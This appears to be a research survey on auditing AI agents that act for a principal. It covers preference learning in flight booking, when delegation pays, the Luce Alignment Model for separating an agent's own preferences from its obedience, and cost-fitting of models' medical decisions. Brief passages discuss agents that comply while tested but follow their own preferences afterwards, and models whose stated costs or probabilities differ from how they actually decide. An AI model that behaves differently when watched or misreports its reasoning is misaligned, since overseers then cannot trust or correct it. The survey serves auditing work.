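The highest score an agent can reach falls further when it has seen only a few of the principal's choices, even if the principal never makes mistakes. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, simulated 624 airline passengers with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the passenger wanted. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

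They compared the models with an ideal learner, which assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences and updates the probabilities after every choice. It matched 58% of the passengers' choices after one round and 81% after five. No method could be expected to do better, since five choices don't fully reveal what a passenger wants. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, improved only from 45% to 51%, and human assistants from 39% to 47%. The ideal learner's score shows that Gemini missed most of what it could have learned. Without that score, an auditor might attribute the 51% to the difficulty of the task.

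Finally, the auditor has to allow for chance. With 13 questions, a match rate of 74% has a standard error of about 12 points, so the auditor can't distinguish 74% from the 65% floor using one person's answers. Ellis and Huang could detect a difference of three points because they averaged results from 267 people. An auditor with only one principal would need more than 200 of that principal's choices to reduce the standard error to three points.

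### Counting what the mismatches cost

An auditor might compare two AI travel agents on 40 bookings that the principal has also made herself. Each mismatch lowers an agent's match rate by the same amount, whether the agent picked a flight that the principal likes almost as much as her own choice or one that she would hate.

| Agent | Bookings matched | Mismatches | Average loss per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
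| First | 30 of 40 (75%) | 8 that cost her $10 each, 2 that cost her $150 each | $9.50 |
| Second | 36 of 40 (90%) | 4 that cost her $250 each | $25.00 |

The second agent matches more of her choices, but she is better off with the first.

In practice, models do differ in how bad their mistakes are. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B to imitate the ideal learner and another to give the answers that passengers actually wanted. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined what these copies did when they disagreed with the ideal learner. On average, the first copy gave the learner's second choice a probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The other copy gave them 48% and 26%, so more of its mistakes were probably serious. Both copies made more mistakes when the learner had no clear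 favourite, and this pattern was stronger in the first copy. A mistake between two nearly equal flights does the passenger little harm, but it lowers the match rate as much as any other mistake.

Kim and colleagues could calculate utility losses exactly because they had chosen the utility functions. With a real principal, the auditor has to estimate the losses. If her past choices imply that she would pay $30 to save an hour, a flight that is $20 cheaper but two hours longer leaves her $40 worse off. The auditor can also show her both flights and ask how much money would make her accept the one the agent chose. Both estimates are uncertain, so the auditor should check whether other plausible values would change the verdict. If the agent looks acceptable at $30 an hour but not at $40, the auditor needs a better estimate before giving a verdict.

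### Deciding whether to delegate

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should delegate to an agent that doesn't fully share her values, which depends on how much she wants to delegate. They prove that, under certain conditions, it is rational for her to be willing to hand over any decision whatsoever only if she would agree with the agent's preferences between options once she learned what it believed and wanted. Otherwise, there is some decision that she would do better to make herself. An audit of flight choices provides far too little evidence to establish such broad agreement.

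The standard is much lower for gambles that the principal or the agent can accept or reject, which Herrmann and colleagues analyse. The loss from a decision is the amount lost by accepting a gamble that turns out badly, or the amount missed by rejecting one that would have paid off. The expected loss is the average of these losses, weighted by how likely each gamble and each outcome is. If both parties would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's expected loss is no greater than her own.

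Her own loss matters because she makes mistakes too. Suppose the traveller made her 40 bookings carefully for the audit, so they are a fair standard. When she books in a hurry, her choices are $5 worse on average, and each booking takes time that she values at $15, so doing the job herself costs her $20 a booking. She should therefore use the first agent, which costs her $9.50 a booking even though it disagrees with her a quarter of the time, but not the second, which costs her $25 despite its match rate of 90%.

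She can do better still by delegating only some of her bookings. Suppose 10 of the 40 trips were abroad, and the first agent made both of its $150 mistakes on those trips. Its mistakes then cost her an average of $2.67 per domestic booking and $30 per foreign one. She should let it book domestic trips and keep booking foreign ones herself. The auditor noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it could be a coincidence and is worth checking on new trips before she relies on it.

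The main weakness of this calculation is that it can miss rare but expensive mistakes. If an agent makes no $150 mistakes in 40 bookings, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, using a 95% confidence limit. That would add almost $11 to the average cost of a booking, enough to change many decisions. A principal can protect herself by limiting what the agent may do without asking, for example by requiring her approval for any ticket above a certain price.

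An agent may also have options that the principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In their example, Alice can open any of three boxes with uncertain payoffs, while Bob can open the same three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box unless its expected payoff is negative. If the payoffs are in dollars and every box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages $0.67 a box and Bob averages $1.90. Alice would therefore gain from delegating to Bob even if he charged her $1 a box, which she would prefer not to pay.

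By Herrmann and colleagues' score, Bob's advantage is $1.46, because the score also counts the payoffs that Alice and Bob each missed as losses. Alice should use the difference in average payoffs, $1.23, to decide what fee to accept. If Bob charged $1.40, she would keep only $0.50 a box, less than she makes alone.

Giving an agent more options can also make delegation worse. A travel agent that can buy non-refundable tickets can make mistakes that a search tool can't, so the audit has to include the options the agent will have when deployed. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that, for small, frequent decisions, the principal could also alternate between delegating and choosing for herself until it is clear which works better. They caution that this trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

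## Telling shared preferences from obedience

An agent that always books the flight its principal would have chosen may share her preferences, or it may have different ones and follow hers anyway. The bookings are the same either way, but the difference matters if the agent becomes less obedient, for example after its provider updates the model or when nobody is monitoring it.

In the earlier flight example, the principal would pick the daytime flight for $210. Suppose two agents always book it for her. The first shares her ranking of flights, while the second would rather have the $380 non-stop. If both start following their own preferences one time in ten, the first agent's bookings don't change, but the second will book about four non-stop flights in every 40 trips, costing her about $680 more.

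Language models seem to have preferences of their own. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they picked. All 20 tended to avoid requests for product or service recommendations, which is a drawback in a shopping agent. But these preferences are about which tasks to do, so they don't show which flight a model would favour.

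Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model, from March 2026, separates alignment, which is how similar the agent's own preferences are to the principal's, from compliance, which is the probability that the agent follows the principal's preferences instead of its own. General tests of random choice can't separate the two, because choices that switch between two stable preferences always fit a random utility model. The Luce Alignment Model can because it relies on stronger assumptions about how both parties choose.

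### The Luce rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a positive weight, and that people pick an option with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all the options available. If the daytime flight has a weight of 3, the overnight flight 2 and the non-stop 1, a traveller picks them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The weights serve as utilities. Only their proportions matter, so weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 describe the same traveller.

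If the non-stop is sold out, the probabilities become 3/5 for the daytime flight and 2/5 for the overnight one, so the daytime flight is still one and a half times as likely to be chosen. Under the Luce rule, the ratio between two options' probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If every option has some chance of being picked, the Luce rule is the only rule that has it.

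The rule handles near-duplicates badly. Suppose the menu has only the daytime and overnight flights, and a second airline adds an identical daytime flight. The weights are now 3, 3 and 2, so the overnight flight's probability falls from 2/5 to 1/4. A traveller who flies overnight 40% of the time would probably keep doing so.

The rule has a more solid basis for language models, because Buchanan and Foster show that it exactly describes how a model picks a one-letter answer to a given prompt. The model computes a score for each possible answer, and the answer's weight is exp(score / temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls how random the answers are. But adding a flight changes the prompt, which can change the scores of the other flights, so the model's choices may violate independence when the menu changes.

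### Mixing two preferences

In Suleymanov's model, the principal has utilities u and the agent has its own utilities v. The agent follows the principal's Luce rule with probability α, its compliance, and its own Luce rule the rest of the time. It picks option x from menu S with probability

α × u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) × v(x)/v(S),

where u(S) and v(S) are the total utilities of the options in S.

His worked example has three options, which could be the three flights. The auditor observes these probabilities:

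| Menu | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, overnight, non-stop | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Daytime, overnight | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 |
| Daytime, non-stop | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Overnight, non-stop | 2/3, 1/3 | 8/15, 7/15 |

The principal's choices satisfy independence, with utilities of (1, 2/3, 1/3). The agent's choices violate it because the agent is equally likely to pick the daytime and overnight flights from the full menu, but slightly favours the overnight flight when the non-stop is missing.

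The auditor doesn't yet know that this agent follows the principal's preferences half the time and its own the other half, or that its own utilities are (1, 2, 3), the reverse of her ranking. The agent picks the daytime flight over the overnight one 3/5 of the time when it follows her preferences and 1/3 of the time when it follows its own. If those are the only two flights, it picks the daytime one 7/15 of the time overall.

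When the non-stop is added, the agent picks it in 1/6 of the choices it makes on her behalf and in 1/2 of the choices it makes for itself. Her preference now accounts for 5/8 of the remaining choices, and the agent's own preference for 3/8. The agent picks the daytime flight in 3/5 of the first group and 1/3 of the second, so the flight's share of the remaining choices is 5/8 × 3/5 + 3/8 × 1/3, or 1/2.

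A violation therefore occurs only if the two preferences differ over the pair and the third option attracts different shares of the two kinds of choices. Adding the overnight flight to the daytime flight and the non-stop doesn't meet the second condition. The overnight flight attracts a third of each kind, so the agent still splits its remaining choices evenly between the other two.

Suleymanov proves that the agent violates independence somewhere if and only if its preferences differ from the principal's and its compliance is partial. The "only if" direction is simple, because in every other case a single Luce rule describes the agent's choices, so independence holds. The agent follows the principal's Luce rule at α = 1 and its own at α = 0, and the two rules are the same if the two sets of utilities are proportional.

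For the other direction, we divide the principal's utility for each option by the agent's. Suppose we start with two options that have different ratios and add a third. The balance between the two preferences stays the same only if the third option's ratio is a particular weighted average of the other two, which puts it strictly between them. In that case, we can instead start with the middle option and one of the outer ones, then add the other outer option. Its ratio can't lie between theirs, so the balance must change. For the flights, the ratios are 1, 1/3 and 1/9, with the overnight flight in the middle.

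### Calculating compliance

Write P for the agent's observed probabilities and H for the principal's. For two options x and y that appear in both menus S and T, Suleymanov defines two measures:

- Own instability is P(x,S)P(y,T) − P(y,S)P(x,T). It is zero if the agent satisfies independence for these options and menus.
- Composite instability is P(x,S)H(y,T) + H(x,S)P(y,T) − P(y,S)H(x,T) − H(y,S)P(x,T). It makes the same comparison between the two parties, in both directions.

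Compliance is the first divided by the second. To see why, let Q be the probabilities when the agent follows its own preferences, so that P = αH + (1 − α)Q. Substituting this into the agent's own instability gives

α² × (own instability of H) + (1 − α)² × (own instability of Q) + α(1 − α) × (composite instability of H and Q).

The first two terms are zero because H and Q both follow the Luce rule. Substituting into the composite instability of P and H gives

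2α × (own instability of H) + (1 − α) × (composite instability of H and Q),

and again the first term is zero. Dividing one result by the other leaves α.

In the flight example, let x be the daytime flight and y the overnight one, and compare the full menu with the menu that contains only those two:

- Own instability: 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45.
- Composite instability: 1/3 × 2/5 + 1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 3/5 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 2/45.
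- Compliance: 1/45 divided by 2/45, or 1/2.

The auditor can now remove the principal's part from the agent's choices by computing Q = (P − αH)/(1 − α). For the full menu this gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent's own utilities are (1, 2, 3), compared with the principal's (1, 2/3, 1/3). The agent has strong preferences that are the opposite of hers, even though it seemed almost indifferent between the flights.

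The model also has conditions that real data might not meet. The ratio must be between 0 and 1 and the same for every comparison that shows a violation. In the example, the overnight and non-stop flights again give 1/2 (−1/45 divided by −2/45). Removing the principal's part also must not leave a negative probability.

### When only the agent's choices are on record

An auditor who can't see the principal's choices needs at least four options. In Suleymanov's second example, the principal's utilities for options A to D are (1, 2, 4, 5), the agent's are (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2), and the agent's compliance is 75%. The auditor sees only how often the agent picks each option from each menu.

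The auditor sets both parties' utility for A to 1 and guesses a number k for the principal's utility for B. For each menu that contains A and B, the next step is to calculate g = k × P(A) − P(B). If the guess is right, the principal's part cancels out, because she picks B exactly k times as often as A. What remains is inversely proportional to the agent's total utility for the menu, so 1/g is proportional to that total. The menus ABCD and AB together contain the same options as ABC and ABD, which means that

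1/g(ABCD) + 1/g(AB) = 1/g(ABC) + 1/g(ABD).

With k = 2, the left side is 8 + 6 and the right side is 7⅓ + 6⅔. Both equal 14, so the guess is a solution. The equation has two more solutions, 0.8 and about 1.34. The value 0.8 is the agent's own utility for B, since the argument also works with the parties reversed. The value 1.34 is spurious. To eliminate it, the auditor repeats the calculation for C and D and works out the compliance that each pair of solutions implies. Only 75%, or equivalently 25% with the parties reversed, fits all three options.

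The auditor still can't tell which utilities are the principal's and which are the agent's. A principal with utilities of (1, 2, 4, 5) whom the agent follows 75% of the time produces the same choices as a principal with utilities of (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2) whom it follows 25% of the time, so more data from the agent won't help. The auditor could assume that compliance is above one half, but it would be safer to ask the principal. The first candidate principal picks D over A five times in six, and the second does so one time in six. If the auditor asks the principal to choose between D and A five times, her majority answer will identify the right candidate about 96% of the time.

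This recovery is generic, as *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) defines the term, which means it works for all utilities and compliance levels except a set of "measure zero". Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of landing in that set, but they could land close to it, and small errors in the data could then ruin the result.

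Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, studies the same kind of mixture and explains that three options aren't always enough when the two Luce rules have unequal shares. Tang gives a method for estimating the utilities from samples when the shares are known, but says it is unclear how to estimate the shares efficiently. Suleymanov's procedure doesn't solve this problem, because it starts from exact probabilities, not samples.

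Suleymanov suggests using the agent-only case to detect an agent that obeys while it is being tested and follows its own preferences afterwards. If compliance is 90% in the laboratory but either 70% or 30% in the field, it has fallen whichever field figure is right. This would be valuable if the estimates were good enough.

### When the agent and the principal choose identically

The method can't separate obedience from shared preferences when the agent's probabilities match the principal's in every menu, because both instabilities are then zero and the formula gives 0/0. The agent may be fully obedient, whatever its own preferences, or it may share the principal's preferences and have any level of compliance. The two agents at the start of this section are in this position, so the model can't distinguish them until one of them disobeys.

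An auditor can learn a little more by testing the agent with several invented principals. If the agent faithfully serves one principal who loves non-stop flights and another who avoids them, it can't share both preferences, so it must be obeying at least one of the principals. This is good evidence that the agent can set its own preferences aside, but it doesn't reveal what those preferences are.

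### How many repetitions the method needs

The formula uses probabilities, which an auditor has to estimate by repeating each menu. In the flight example, let a and b be the shares of the daytime and overnight flights in the full menu, and t the daytime flight's share when only those two are on offer. Own instability is then a − (a + b)t. With n independent repetitions of each menu, its variance is approximately

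[(1 − t)²a(1 − a) + t²b(1 − b) + 2t(1 − t)ab + (a + b)²t(1 − t)]/n.

With a = b = 1/3 and t = 7/15, this variance is 562/(2,025n). For 1/45 to be two standard errors from zero, n has to be 4 × 562, or 2,248. With that many repetitions of each menu, the auditor has only about a 50% chance of getting a significant result. An 80% chance requires about 4,400 repetitions.

The estimate of compliance would still be rough. Even with 2,250 repetitions and an auditor who knows the principal's probabilities exactly, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so a true value of 50% could easily come out as 30% or 70%.

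Detecting any difference between the agent's choices and the principal's is far easier. The principal picks the daytime flight over the non-stop 75% of the time, and the agent does so 50% of the time. With 16 repetitions, that difference is two standard errors from zero. The next table holds each party's utilities fixed and varies compliance.

| Compliance | Repetitions to detect a departure from the principal | Repetitions per menu to detect a violation of independence |
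|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 2,250 |
| 80% | 91 | 6,600 |
| 95% | 1,280 | 80,600 |

The method therefore works least well for an agent that mostly obeys but whose preferences are very different from its principal's. A principal has most reason to worry about this kind of agent if its obedience might weaken.

Stronger preferences make the task easier. If the principal's utilities are (9, 1, 1) and the agent's are (1, 9, 10), 175 repetitions are enough at a compliance of 50%.

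Thousands of repetitions may be affordable with a simple system. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports 299,463 calls to a commercial decision model for a total of $6.79. An agent that searches the web before each booking would cost far more, and no human principal will answer the same question 2,250 times. If she answered each menu 50 times, sampling error in her answers alone would give composite instability a standard error of about 0.08, nearly twice its true value of 2/45. In practice, therefore, the auditor needs an invented principal with known utilities.

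These numbers are in line with older work on independence. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) report that Luce estimated a simple test would take thousands of samples, and that the standard statistical tests often reject data that satisfy independence, even in very large samples. They show that the number of samples needed to catch every possible violation grows at least with the square root of the sum of the menu sizes. If an auditor tests every possible menu, that sum is 5,110 for ten options and about 10.5 million for twenty, so it is sensible to test only pairs and trios.

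### Violations with other causes

The formula is valid only if the agent really does switch between two Luce rules. If it does something else, the result can be badly wrong even with unlimited data. Applying the formula to five invented agents, with the principal's flight utilities except in the third row, gives these results:

| What the agent does | What the formula implies |
|---|---|
| Shares her preferences, but takes the first flight on the list 10% of the time, with the fastest flights first | 90% compliance and a preference of its own for fast flights |
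| Shares her preferences, but picks at random 10% of the time | 90% compliance and no preference of its own |
| Exactly copies a principal who violates independence herself | 50% compliance |
| Follows her 50% of the time with three flights and 60% with two, and otherwise follows utilities of (1, 2, 3) | 20%, 69% or 100% compliance, depending on the pair of flights |
| Gives her preferences and its own equal weight in every choice | 0% compliance |

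The first agent takes the top flight from a list sorted by speed, so it chooses as if it preferred fast flights, though it has no hidden preference for speed. If the auditor shuffles the list, the agent's choices become random, and it looks like the second agent.

The third result follows from the definitions. When the two parties' probabilities are identical, composite instability is twice own instability, so the ratio is 1/2 unless both are zero. An auditor can avoid this mistake by first checking that the principal satisfies independence. The fourth agent fails the requirement that every comparison give the same ratio, although an auditor might need a lot of data to notice.

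The last agent shows a deeper problem with the definition of compliance. In every decision, it compromises between the principal's preferences and its own instead of switching between them. If it scores each flight by the square root of the product of the two utilities, it follows a single Luce rule and so satisfies independence. Its choices differ from the principal's, so the model classes it as wholly disobedient, even though it gives her preferences as much weight as its own. An agent that weighs several considerations before answering seems at least as likely to compromise as to switch at random.

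Evidence suggests that violations with other causes are common. Rajput and colleagues tested a decision model that sorted texts into categories, such as types of banking question, by adding options that should not have affected the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival. Even an unrelated option, which the model almost never chose, typically shifted the logarithm of those odds by 0.20 to 0.23, enough to turn 50/50 into about 55/45. In the flight example, partial obedience to a principal with opposite preferences shifts it by only 0.13. An auditor who found a violation of that size couldn't attribute it to disobedience without ruling out ordinary effects of the menu.

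Some of these effects were systematic. An option that resembled the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer. When the added option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the Luce rule predicted about 49%. The distortion also grew with the length of the list, reaching about 1 on the same logarithmic scale with 255 options, so audits should use short lists. Rajput and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but that method picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often and would test a different procedure from the one a deployed agent uses.

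Order effects can be large too. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), AI shopping agents chose among three products, and being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the worst violations of independence came from models with a severe bias towards one position. Position bias can't fully explain the violations, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite always picked the same letter when the two portfolios were identical, yet scored 0.802 out of 1 for independence, one of the better results.

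### Applications so far

Suleymanov's paper contains the two constructed examples but no experiment, and nobody appears to have published results from using this method to estimate a real agent's compliance. Ellis and Huang cite the model as background and point out that an agent can also fail its principal by misjudging what she wants. In the Luce Alignment Model, the resulting mistakes would appear as the agent's own preferences.

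The closest work to an application is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). Abels and colleagues gave language models 24 sets of priorities about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these priorities conflicted. The researchers used the moves to estimate each model's preferences together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, including short-sighted planning, repeating earlier moves, and random lapses.

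The estimated preferences broadly matched the instructed priorities, though the differences varied between models and games. Preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict what the models did in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict behaviour in the others. These results are useful evidence about whether agents act on the priorities they receive, but they can't show whether a departure comes from weak obedience or from strong preferences of the model's own, because Abels and colleagues estimate one set of preferences for each instructed model.

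The same design could provide a first test of the Luce Alignment Model. An auditor could give one agent several invented principals with known utilities, shuffle short menus, and estimate the agent's own utilities separately for each principal. The estimates should be the same for every principal if they reflect the agent's own utilities. If they differ, the auditor has probably measured something else, such as a misunderstanding of the principal's instructions.

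## Separating what the agent believes from what it wants

An agent that shares its principal's preferences may still choose differently from her because it judges the facts differently. Suppose a clinic has an AI agent that decides whether to treat patients for an infection or wait. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, and waiting when the patient is ill is a missed case. If p is the probability of illness, treating has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm, and waiting has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed case. Treating is therefore better when

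p > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + missed-case cost).

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

Suppose an auditor finds that the agent starts treating when a patient's true risk reaches 20%. The agent may estimate risk correctly and weigh a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. Or it may weigh the two errors equally, which makes it treat at an estimated risk of 50%, and mistake a true risk of 20% for 50%. Other combinations of risk estimates and error weights would also explain the finding.

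| Agent reads a true 20% risk as | Weight on a missed case, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 67% | 0.5 |

The odds are p/(1 − p), and the agent treats a patient when the odds it perceives, multiplied by its weight on a missed case, exceed 1. If it overstates all odds by the same factor, the factor and the weight affect its decisions only through their product. That product is 4 in every row, so the four agents treat the same patients, and we can't tell them apart by observing more decisions of this kind.

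The difference matters when conditions change. If the clinic also thinks a missed case is four times as bad, the first agent serves it well, while the third makes the right decisions only because its two faults cancel out. If the third agent gets an accurate risk calculator, it will stop treating patients with a 40% risk.

An agent may also know more than its principal. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 10%, while the agent, which has read the whole file, puts it at 30%. They will decide differently even if both consider a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm. A pooled test would count this against the agent, although the doctor might well have agreed with the agent if she had read the file.

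The auditor can state the probability, as many lottery experiments do. If the agents took the stated risk at face value, each would start treating at the figure in the left-hand column, and the auditor could tell them apart. But a deployed agent usually has to estimate the risk itself, and stating it can change how the agent chooses.

### Fitting costs to decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask the model for its own probability and use that to interpret its decisions:

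1. Describe a patient and ask the model how likely the patient is to have a certain condition.
2. Separately, describe the same patient and ask whether the model can make a diagnosis, and what it would be if it had to make one. The answers give one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.
3. Write down the expected cost of each action, using the reported probability and unknown costs for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral.
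4. Find the costs that make the model's actual decisions most likely, assuming that it picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(−expected cost). This is the logit model, a form of the Luce rule.

Suppose the costs are 5 for wrongly diagnosing the condition, 20 for wrongly ruling it out and 2.5 for deferring, and the model reports a 30% probability that the condition is present. The expected costs are then 3.5 for diagnosing, 6 for ruling out and 2.5 for deferring, so the model diagnoses the condition 26% of the time, rules it out 2% of the time and defers 72% of the time. Doubling all three costs would raise the share of deferrals to 88% without changing which action is best. The model's preferences are therefore given by the ratios between the costs, while their overall size shows only how reliably it picks its best action.

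Deferral makes it possible to estimate a second ratio. Without noise, this model would rule out the condition at probabilities below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. The upper threshold implies that the model treats deferring as half as bad as a false alarm, and the lower threshold implies that it treats deferring as one-eighth as bad as a missed case.

Yamin and colleagues applied the method to four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The first two used patient records, and the other two used probability models that clinicians had specified. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

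### Fitted costs and reported costs

They also asked each model for the relative costs of the three outcomes, once for the condition in general and once for each patient. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's reported probabilities, implied the model's actual decision.

| Model | Fitted costs | Reported costs, general | Reported costs, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
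| GPT-5 High | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

Every model's stated priorities gave more weight to avoiding missed cases, relative to avoiding false alarms, than its decisions did. An auditor who relied on a model's stated priorities would therefore expect it to be more cautious about missed cases than it is.

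The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to explain the same decisions, but this advantage should be small with only three costs to fit. A bigger concern is that the models deferred almost every time in some settings, and a very low deferral cost fits that behaviour nearly perfectly. This probably explains why GPT-5 Minimal's fitted costs matched 98.6% of its diabetes decisions while its general reported costs matched none. Without the diabetes decisions, the average match for its fitted costs falls to about 77%.

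Llama's per-patient reports matched its decisions better than its fitted costs did for heart disease, fever and crying. The fitted costs had the higher average match only because they did much better for diabetes, at 75% against 42% for the reports.

Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, which was about what the relative costs "should be" in a clinical decision support system. A model could answer that sincerely and still apply different costs in its own decisions, as people often do. To test whether an agent can describe its own behaviour, an auditor should ask which costs it used. With either wording, reported costs are a poor substitute for auditing the agent's decisions.

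### Changing the costs

A clinic could respond to a bad result by writing its own costs into the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tried this with several sets of costs and refitted the model's costs each time. They measured how far the fitted ratio of missed-case to false-alarm cost moved toward the requested ratio, on a logarithmic scale. If the fitted ratio starts at 2 and the clinic asks for 8, a new ratio of 4 is halfway there. They counted 80% to 120% of the distance as approximately on target, or a ratio of about 6.1 to 10.6 in this example.

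The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 High and in 25% for GPT-5 Minimal. Of the four models, this happened most often with DeepSeek. GPT-5 High was the most likely to reach the target, GPT-5 Minimal to fall short of it, and Llama to overshoot it. Putting a clinic's costs in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent has adopted them, and the clinic should rerun the audit with the prompt in place.

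The researchers also tested whether fitted costs could predict how much a prompt would help. They calculated the total cost of each model's decisions, using the clinic's costs and patients' true conditions, before and after the prompt. They then compared the actual reduction with two predictions, both of which kept the model's reported probabilities:

- If the model adopts the requested costs exactly, the correlation between predicted and actual reductions is 0.56.
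- If the model adopts the costs fitted to its decisions after the prompt, the correlation is 0.91.

The first figure is useful for planning because an auditor can calculate it before trying the prompt. The second isn't a forecast, because it uses decisions the models made with the prompt in place. But it suggests that the first prediction went wrong mainly because the models adopted the requested costs imperfectly, and that a change in costs describes the prompt's effect well.

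### Why a stated probability changed the apparent preferences

Giving a model accurate probabilities should improve its beliefs without changing its preferences. If so, the auditor can predict the benefit by replacing the reported probabilities with the true ones and keeping the fitted costs. Yamin and colleagues found that this prediction correlated negatively with the actual benefit (−0.26). When they also replaced the costs with ones fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

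The fitted costs changed because the models became more decisive. If a model defers whenever its probability is between 10% and 90%, its implied deferral cost is a tenth of the cost of a false alarm. If it defers only between 40% and 60% once the prompt includes a probability, the implied deferral cost rises to four-tenths, as it would if the model had started to dislike deferring.

This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which added no medical information. With that estimate in the prompt, fitted costs matched 100% of GPT-5 High's decisions, up from 74.6%, and 94.5% of DeepSeek's, up from 73.1%. The models seem to apply a clear rule when the prompt includes a probability and something looser when it doesn't.

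Part of the change may instead have been in the models' beliefs. The prompt described the probability as one that "has been estimated", without naming the estimator, so a model might have assumed it came from a proper assessment. Deferring is more attractive when further tests could reveal more than when someone has already done the work. The three-cost formula has no separate term for what the model expects to learn by waiting, so any change in that expectation shows up as a change in the cost of deferral.

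Preferences that an auditor measures with stated probabilities may therefore not carry over to an agent that estimates risks itself. An operator could also have the agent write down a probability before each decision, which may make its choices easier to predict. The operator would still need to check that the resulting trade-offs are the ones the principal wants.

### Whether the agent acts on the probability it reports

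The method works only if the agent acts on the probability it reports. If it reports 20% but acts as though the risk were 50%, the auditor will conclude that it weighs a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm, when in fact it weighs them equally.

Yamin and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to errors in the reported probabilities. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median fitted ratios by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2%. Asking for the probability in a prompt that also stated the costs made little difference for three of the models, but a larger one for Llama, whose ratio of missed-case to false-alarm cost changed by a median of 0.59.

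These checks reduce concern about random errors but not about consistent bias. A model that always understates the odds by a factor of four will do so in all five reports, and averaging them won't remove the error.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter check, made up of two tests, to the same four medical problems and the same models. A model's reports fail the first test, sufficiency, if its decisions contain information that the reports left out. This would be the case if, among all the patients for whom the model reported a 30% risk, the ones it diagnosed as ill turned out to be ill more often than the ones it didn't. The second test, monotonicity, requires the model to move towards diagnosing illness as its reported probability rises.

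All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed the sufficiency test. The failures were fairly small for the two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% to 6% for these models, compared with 15% for Llama. Monotonicity held strictly in nine combinations and weakly in six, and failed only for Llama on fever.

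Together, the two tests cover everything we can learn from such data without making assumptions about the model's preferences. If a model passes both, it behaves just as some approximately rational chooser who believed the reported probabilities would. But Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. For example, an agent would pass if it reported 20% whenever it acted on 50% and distorted all other odds by the same factor. Its reports would still contain all its information in a different form, and its decisions would still change with them. The tests therefore can't distinguish the agents in the clinic example.

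Another approach is to vary the penalties for errors and see whether the probability at which the agent acts changes as it should. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for three probability judgments and 13 decisions on each of 500 cases in three settings. The settings were screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some decisions came with an explicit probability threshold, some with penalties for errors, and some as a bet. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 20%, and a bet that wins four points or loses one should lead to the same choice.

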